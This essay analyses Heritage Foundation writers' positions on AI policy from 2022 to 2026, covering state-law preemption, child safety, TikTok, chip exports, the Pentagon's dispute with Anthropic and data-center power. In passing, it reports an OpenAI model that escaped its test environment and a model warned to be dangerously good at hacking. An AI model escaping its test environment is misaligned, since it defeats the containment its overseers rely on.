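Hodges and Cochrane proposed a way to keep state AI laws without forcing companies to follow a patchwork of them. Congress would let the federal government and the states issue voluntary "AI charters" to companies with advanced consumer products. A company could keep following each state's laws, or it could choose one government's charter, meet its conditions on matters such as child safety, transparency and ideological bias, and get some protection from lawsuits in return. In their example, if Elon Musk's company xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not apply conflicting or stricter rules to Grok on any issue the charter covered.

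They compare this to corporate law, where a company that incorporates in Delaware follows Delaware's rules on certain internal affairs even if it does business elsewhere. But those rules mostly concern shareholders and directors, who chose to be involved with the company. A charter for Grok would affect people who have no vote in Texas, such as a teenager in Los Angeles.

Banking is a closer and less encouraging comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. South Dakota then lifted its cap on interest rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. States would have similar reasons to compete for AI companies.

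Hodges and Cochrane saw this danger and proposed minimum federal protections to prevent a race to the bottom. But where companies prefer looser rules, a state that demanded more than the minimum would still lose business to a state that didn't. Some companies might choose a strict charter to win the trust of parents or schools, but the companies that most need strict rules are the least likely to want them. How well the proposal would work therefore depends almost entirely on the federal minimums, which Hodges and Cochrane don't specify.

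Later events have also made their example less persuasive. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over sexualized images that Grok had made of women and children. If Texas had chartered Grok, xAI might have argued that Texas, rather than California, should handle the matter.

### Chatbots, children and deepfakes

Heritage's writers agree most about protecting children. In a May 2025 podcast that Dupré describes, Hodges criticized Meta after The Wall Street Journal reported that its chatbots would have sexual conversations with minors, and said it was "ridiculous" to rely on such apps without safeguards. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025), a visiting researcher at the center, defended state laws against chatbots that encourage self-harm or impersonate real people. Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards before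 overriding conflicting state laws.

The most disturbing evidence comes from individual cases such as those of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who both killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. These cases show that safeguards failed, but not how often chatbots harm children. Thayer cites a four-week randomized trial in which features such as voice modestly reduced loneliness, while people who used the chatbots heavily were lonelier. The second finding is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. The case for protecting minors doesn't depend on settling this, because few people would defend sexual chatbots for children even if they did no measurable harm.

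It is less clear who should pay when a chatbot does cause harm. Dorsey complains that Section 230 let social media companies escape accountability and doesn't want Congress to repeat the mistake with AI. But Dorsey's model for combining standards with preemption is the RISE Act, a Senate bill that would likewise shield AI developers from some lawsuits, though only if they disclosed more about their models.

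The center's main AI papers contain little about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Cochrane had defended a similar state law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Laws like these fit Heritage's views on free speech fairly well because they depend on whether a person consented and don't require officials to judge a political opinion.

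Political deepfakes are a harder issue for Heritage. Frederick and Denton worried that the Chinese military would use deepfakes for propaganda. Swanson and Richards worry more about the response to deepfakes, and expect AI to bring "even more furious calls to censor and suppress". They prefer many competing models and better ways to trace where information comes from. This suggests they would oppose most bans on deepfakes in election campaigns.

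### From state laws to competition

In December 2025, with Congress still unable to agree, Trump tried to limit state AI laws himself. His executive order created a task force to sue states, told the commerce secretary to list objectionable laws, and threatened some states' federal broadband money. R Street welcomed the order, but Jipping and Malcolm were doubtful, even though they thought a national framework could be "laudable".

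Jipping and Malcolm objected mainly on legal grounds. Because Congress had passed no AI law that could override the states, the administration would have to rely partly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which the Constitution bars some state interference with trade. The doctrine mainly targets laws that favor a state's own businesses, but state AI laws generally treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court also refused to strike down a California law merely because it raised costs in other states. Jipping and Malcolm feared that a broad attack on "onerous" laws would take away powers that the Constitution leaves to the states, including the power to protect children.

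The White House addressed some of these concerns in March with its *National Policy Framework* (2026). It asked Congress to require age checks, which could be as simple as a parent's confirmation, and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development, but they could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children. But a law written specifically for chatbots may not count as generally applicable. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) that courts might take years to settle what the phrase means for AI.

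Swanson and Richards followed with their paper in June. They are thankful that the federal system divides power, but they warn that a patchwork of "ill-considered state laws" would destroy America's competitive edge. On safety, they seek a middle way between effective altruists, whom they describe as fearing that AI will cause a catastrophe, and accelerationists, who think the benefits far outweigh the risks. Their position is closer to the accelerationists', since they reject a pause in AI development and trust human ingenuity.

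A month later, Swanson (2026) was blunter in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, calling a partnership between government and "Big AI" in the name of safety "the ultimate threat" and writing that competition is often the best regulation. Swanson fears that companies such as Anthropic will get safety rules that lock in one or two leading companies, which will then work with officials to censor people as social media companies did. Swanson also thinks good AI can defeat bad AI, citing Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used an open-source model to repel an attack by an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment.

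Competition works best when the person choosing a product is also the one it might hurt. A business can drop an AI provider that leaks its data. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack didn't choose the attacker's model, and a lonely 13-year-old may prefer the chatbot with the fewest limits. In Hodges's own example, Meta's chatbots, competition made the product less safe. According to the Journal's report, Mark Zuckerberg pushed ahead with them partly because he feared missing out on the market.

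The biggest change between 2025 and 2026 was in how Heritage's writers treated the states. Cochrane called them laboratories of democracy and the first line of defense against Big Tech, while Swanson complains of "thousands of anti-AI bills" in their legislatures. The perceived threat has also changed. In 2022 Roberts wanted government to act against Big Tech, but Swanson mainly fears that the government and the biggest AI companies will act together.

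But the positions have changed less than the tone suggests. Frederick also feared that companies and officials would work together to censor people, Denton also favored open-source models, and Cochrane also wanted to block California's approach. Swanson still writes that AI poses real challenges for children and that "we should address them", but doesn't say how. Some of the difference may be because Cochrane and Dorsey were responding to a plan to wipe out most state AI laws, while Swanson was responding to a wave of new ones.

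### What Heritage means by the human person

In announcing Swanson's appointment, the Heritage Foundation (2026) said the center's job was to align technology with "human flourishing, safety, and traditional American values". The phrase "the human person" comes from Catholic social thought and refers to someone with a body, a family and a God-given dignity that doesn't depend on being useful or intelligent. Roberts emphasized the family in supporting the 2025 family manifesto, while Swanson spoke of "the dignity of the individual" in the appointment announcement.

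If people need meaningful work to flourish, a future in which machines do the work and the government pays everyone an income would be bad even if nobody were poor. Swanson and Richards call that future almost certainly dystopian. If children become capable adults by reading, writing and doing arithmetic, schools shouldn't let AI do these things for them. And if an embryo is a person, gene editing and IVF belong on the same agenda as chatbots, and Swanson and Richards put them there.

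Swanson and Richards disagree with Thayer about how much government should regulate AI, though all three quote Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The encyclical calls for adequate regulation but adds that "the issue is not limited to regulation". Swanson and Richards stress the second point and urge caution. Thayer argues that companies can't be trusted to look after human flourishing, so government must set limits.

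### The split on the right in 2026

Thayer's proposals include age checks, parental oversight of AI companions, antitrust enforcement against companies that use algorithms to fix prices, and rules against discrimination by AI models. On the use of government power, the America First Policy Institute now sounds more like Heritage did in 2022 than Heritage does. The R Street Institute takes the opposite position. Its *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) called the bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, one of the most radical interventions ever proposed in Congress. Swanson's articles have moved the center toward R Street's position, although R Street puts less emphasis on religion and the family.

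Other conservatives have begun to campaign for AI safeguards. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic had given the group $20 million that February. Swanson could cite the donation as evidence that the company wants regulation for its own benefit, but it wouldn't show that the safeguards are a bad idea, because a rule can benefit both a company and the public.

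The argument intensified in September, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the whole industry to slow down. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Sanders, while Trump called AI risk a hoax.

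Heritage does not appear to have published a response to Amodei's proposal. Swanson, who two months earlier had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, would presumably reject it.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that members of the Congress elected in November want much stricter AI rules, but their bills would have to survive a veto from Trump, whose administration still wants light-touch regulation. One possible compromise is a law that protects children nationally and stops states from regulating how companies build AI. Dorsey and Cochrane asked for something close to this in 2025, and it would address Swanson's complaint about the patchwork of state laws. Heritage would find a federal licensing system for advanced models much harder to accept, because Swanson would see it as the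 partnership between government and Big AI that he fears most.

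## China, chips, the military and electricity

Heritage's writers disagree about how much the government should regulate AI at home, but they all think the United States must stay ahead of China. Swanson and Richards write that China rivals America or is a close second in electric cars, AI and robots, and they reject a pause in AI development partly for that reason. According to Axios, Heritage's priorities for 2026 describe a "New Cold War" in which the United States is falling behind, and call for separating its critical supply chains from China's.

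This premise can support opposite policies. Heritage's writers usually want the government to restrict businesses that would give China data, influence or computing power, and to leave alone businesses that would help Americans build faster. Large technology companies also invoke China when they argue against being regulated. Frederick seems to have rejected that argument, judging by the title of her 2022 report, *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*.

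### TikTok

In *TikTok Generation*, Frederick (2023) called a complete ban the only viable way to protect Americans from the app. Her argument about data starts with TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which is based in Beijing. A 2017 Chinese law requires every organization to assist state intelligence work, and in 2021 the Chinese government took a 1 percent stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. Frederick concedes that American companies also collect a lot of data but argues that American courts and journalists can hold them to account.

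Frederick's best evidence is that TikTok data has already been misused. Leaked recordings of company meetings confirmed that engineers in China had looked at American users' private data, including birthdays and phone numbers. ByteDance then admitted that employees had used TikTok to monitor the locations of at least two American journalists, probably to find out who had leaked the recordings. This shows that people in China could abuse the data, though they seem to have been protecting the company rather than working for the state. Her larger fear is that China will combine TikTok data with records its hackers stole from the federal personnel office, Marriott and Equifax, and use the result for blackmail and espionage. That is plausible, but she has no example of it happening.

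She worries as much about influence. Former ByteDance employees said the company had pushed pro-China stories to Americans through an earlier news app, and leaked documents showed TikTok censoring videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. TikTok's staff could also "heat" a video, or choose to make it go viral.

The record of a House hearing held the day after Frederick's paper appeared also contains an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that the government hadn't justified a ban. Americans use TikTok to speak as well as to watch, and the Supreme Court held in 1965 that they have a right to receive foreign communist propaganda in the mail. This objection is strongest against Frederick's argument about influence, because banning TikTok for promoting pro-China videos, unlike banning it to protect data, would be a government judgment about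 speech. Frederick herself didn't want officials pressing Facebook to remove lawful speech.

Congress passed a law in 2024 that stops app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance gives up control. A sale qualifies only if the president determines that it ends foreign control and rules out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The president can also apply the law to other apps from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Frederick had wanted risk tests for apps from any foreign country.

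The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and found that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China was enough. It therefore didn't need to decide whether fear of propaganda could justify a ban, so it has accepted only the data-security half of Frederick's argument.

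When Trump announced the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025, The Daily Signal reported that Heritage had long held that the app must break completely with its parent company or leave the country. In a joint statement, Hodges and Steve Yates, a China specialist at Heritage, said a "halfway deal" such as a license for the algorithm would leave the threat unchanged. They said Trump should reject such a deal and ban the app if China refused a real sale.

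By Heritage's own standard, Trump should have refused the final TikTok deal, which included an algorithm license. Huamani (2026), in *Trump thanks Xi, hails himself for closing TikTok deal*, reported that ByteDance would license the algorithm to a new American joint venture, which would retrain it on American users' data. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each took 15 percent of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) warned that ByteDance would keep control of the source code and might still be able to manipulate what users see.

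The administration has since gone further. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), concluded that federal employees may have TikTok on their work phones again, because the ban on apps from companies "owned" by ByteDance covers only companies it controls. That is a reasonable reading of "owned", but the office relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for its view that the app is now safe. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) calls the original campaign a moral panic and says it is telling that the concerns disappeared once Trump's friends had a controlling stake. Heritage's writers would deny that the campaign was a moral panic, but they have reason to agree about the timing.

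### Selling chips to China

Under U.S. export controls, companies need a license to ship chips above a performance limit to certain countries. The Commerce Department sets the limit and approves or refuses each application. The rules also cover the machines that make advanced chips and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep the best AI chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, out of China.

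*Trump Must Protect American AI From China* (Smith and Burack 2025), a paper from Heritage's Asian Studies Center, argues for these controls. Smith and Burack credit them with protecting a multi-year American lead and think they can slow China for at least a few years, during "a period of critical AI breakthroughs". They admit that companies often violate the rules and that China is developing substitutes. They also describe how Chinese companies get around the rules by renting restricted chips through the cloud and by using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that can still import the chips. The Trump administration had just rescinded Biden's rule on worldwide chip sales, and Smith and Burack wanted a replacement urgently, especially because Trump had announced huge sales to the Gulf, where the Emirati technology giant G42 had deep ties to Huawei.

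The value of a few years' delay depends on what happens in that time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as central to the debate over controls. If recursive self-improvement happens, even a short lead could matter a great deal.

The industry argues that China will build its own chips anyway, and will do so faster if it can't buy American ones. It also argues that sales to China fund American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Sacks defining winning as the world consolidating "around the American tech stack". But Smith and Burack point out that Sacks also wanted to stop the illegal diversion of advanced chips to China.

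Trump moved toward the industry's view. In 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed itself within months. That December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports, based on licensing records that a House committee released in November, that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that the official in charge, Jeffrey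 Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, notes that the records bear the label "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, as *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports. China was also holding up deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, when most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. At a rough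 guess of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

China's reluctance to buy American chips weakens the argument for selling them, since a government determined to replace them is unlikely to stay dependent on them. But the sales may still have done harm, because Tencent and ByteDance wanted the chips, and a company in Beijing can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data center.

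Heritage Action opposed the sales. West (2026), in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, compares them to selling parts for Apollo 11 to the Soviet Union and argues that supporting free markets does not require selling to the highest bidder. He backs three bills. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use safeguards such as location tracking, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment.

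West says the second bill would write into law Trump's ban on selling China several chips, including the H200. But when West wrote this in May 2026, Trump had been allowing H200 sales for five months. Because of this mistake, West did not have to say that Heritage Action was opposing the president. Heritage Action's campaign page, *Stop Giving China Our Chips!*, is also wrong to say that the same AI chips are used in phones. The chips in dispute run in data centers.

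The administration changed direction in November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a proposed rule that would require licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, to stop Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely. Smith and Burack had warned about this loophole 17 months earlier. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so its effect will depend heavily on enforcement. Other conservatives join Heritage in wanting tighter controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington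 of knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

### Has China caught up?

In July 2026 Swanson wrote that China was no longer nine months behind in AI and had "nearly caught up". He cited two open-source models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which he said nearly matched the best American models at lower cost. Three months earlier, Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities" because it lacks capital, talent and chips.

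Mahmood's description still fits better. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies had stronger models they hadn't released. Mahmood also described a growing Chinese campaign to steal American AI. If Chinese companies depend partly on copying, they could stay close behind without being able to take the lead.

Swanson uses the Chinese models to attack a June White House decision. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking. By Swanson's account, the White House responded by bypassing its own executive order and putting export controls on Fable, a version that was supposed to be safer. A month later, he writes, cheap Chinese models "may nearly match" Fable's hacking abilities. If he is right, the controls held back an American company and did little to improve safety. But "may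 nearly match" is weak support for that conclusion, and even a short delay gives companies time to fix the flaws such a model could find. The controls did not keep Fable off the market for long, since Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available in November.

Heritage had asked for something similar. Smith and Burack wanted rules on exporting chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They wanted to keep American technology from China, while Swanson wanted American companies to be free to sell it, and these aims conflicted in the case of Fable.

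In one of Swanson's own examples, the "good AI" that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's escaped model was GLM 5.2, which came from a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had put on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies and a 25 percent tax credit for building chip factories in the United States. Swanson and Richards call the act's goal sound but side with those who questioned "the vehicle of giant subsidies". They want to rebuild American manufacturing without losing the benefits of trade or adopting industrial policy that does more harm than good.

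Free-market critics of chip subsidies usually object that officials are bad at predicting which companies will succeed, and that companies collect money for factories they would have built anyway. The security argument for subsidies is that no company has a reason to pay for protecting the whole country against a war over Taiwan, so the market will build too few factories at home. That argument is strong, but the government can't use it to decide which companies to support.

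The program's results so far give some support to both sides. The Taiwanese company TSMC received $6.6 billion and is making advanced chips in Arizona. Intel won nearly $8 billion, then delayed its flagship Ohio factory until at least 2030. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants and other promised money, $8.9 billion in total, into about 10 percent of the company's shares. Unlike a grant, the shares let taxpayers gain if Intel recovers. But the government, which also regulates Intel and its competitors, now has a financial reason to favor Intel. Anyone who distrusts industrial policy as much as Swanson and Richards do should find this more worrying than the original subsidy.

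Republicans have also made the tax credit bigger. The One Big Beautiful Bill, which Heritage Action endorsed, raised it to 35 percent.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Swanson and Richards expect AI and robots to be central to military competition with China. Their main example of military AI, though, is a dispute between the Pentagon and an American company, Anthropic. Anthropic's contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human input. The company didn't object to such weapons in principle but thought the technology was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

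"Lawful" allows a great deal here. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The government can also buy, without a warrant, much of the data that Americans' phones and apps produce. The Pentagon's best argument was that elected officials and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public for it and a software supplier doesn't.

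Swanson and Richards nonetheless treat the Pentagon as the side that overreached. They write that it was in effect trying to renegotiate a signed contract, and that it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Instead it labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems. This is a fair account of the dispute. They also note that the White House soon wanted Mythos available to every federal agency, which is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a threat.

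Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. The case was still in the courts when Swanson and Richards published their paper in June.

The dispute also fits poorly with Swanson's warning a month later about a partnership between government and Big AI. Anthropic was resisting the government, and a contract was one of the few things protecting it. Within about four months, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic and restricted one of its models. A government with that much power over a company could still pressure it to censor people, as Swanson fears.

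### Data centers and the grid

Swanson expects American companies to invest more than $6 trillion in chips, networking, power and buildings for AI over five years. He compares this with $3 trillion for the internet over the previous 30 years and calls it ten times the capital intensity. His figures work out to $1.2 trillion a year against $100 billion, a ratio of about 12, before adjusting for inflation or economic growth. In their June paper, he and Richards gave $7.6 trillion and $2.2 trillion, which would make the ratio about 21, so these figures are best taken as a rough indication of scale.

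He also cites estimates that AI data centers are driving nearly three-quarters of current economic growth. Such estimates can be misleading, because much of the equipment is imported and imports don't count toward American output.

He writes that "we are short of electricity and electricians," and the official forecasts support him on electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The range is wide because it is uncertain how many of the planned centers companies will build.

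Heritage wants more oil and gas and less reliance on renewable energy, and Swanson and Richards want faster progress on nuclear power. Gas and nuclear plants can run day and night, which suits data centers. But gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years, and the last two reactors built in Georgia took more than a decade. Solar panels and batteries have made up most of the capacity recently added to the American grid because developers can install them quickly. Turning away from the fastest source of new supply is a strange choice if, as Heritage believes, the country is in a race and short of power.

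Swanson reassures readers about household bills, writing that the big companies are building their own power plants and have agreed with the White House to protect other customers from the added costs. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of PJM's 2024 auction to data centers, though. PJM uses the auction to pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to households. But higher demand doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because more sales help cover the grid's fixed costs. Bills are most likely to rise where demand grows faster than supply, which is the situation Swanson describes.

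A company that builds its own gas plant still competes with everyone else for gas and turbines. If companies intend to cover their costs, they have little to lose from laws that require them to. New Jersey now requires utilities to set special rules for some data centers to protect other customers. Swanson's last reassurance is that many of these worries may disappear once SpaceX puts thousands of data centers into orbit, but that doesn't help people paying electricity bills now.

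He mainly criticized Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year moratorium on the largest data centers in New York, calling it misguided. A statewide ban is a blunt way to deal with problems that differ from town to town, and developers can move to Pennsylvania. But Hochul is a Democrat, and much of the opposition to data centers comes from Republicans. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* collects statements by Republicans who ran for office in 2026. Tom Tiffany, the nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promised that "no data center should be forced on a community that doesn't want it". Andy Biggs in Arizona said data centers must supply their own power, and John James in Michigan put local control first.

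The group is left-leaning and wants to embarrass these candidates, all of whom had voted for the House bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws. The group's claim that the moratorium would have overridden local decisions about data centers is debatable, because the bill never mentioned them and exempted generally applicable laws. The candidates' words are still good evidence of what they thought conservative voters wanted to hear.

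In June, Swanson and Richards asked whether people who object to data centers are worried about AI, rising prices or any large building nearby. By July, Swanson was confident that "most data-center concerns can be solved". He may be right, but Tiffany holds that local residents should have the final say even if China is building faster.
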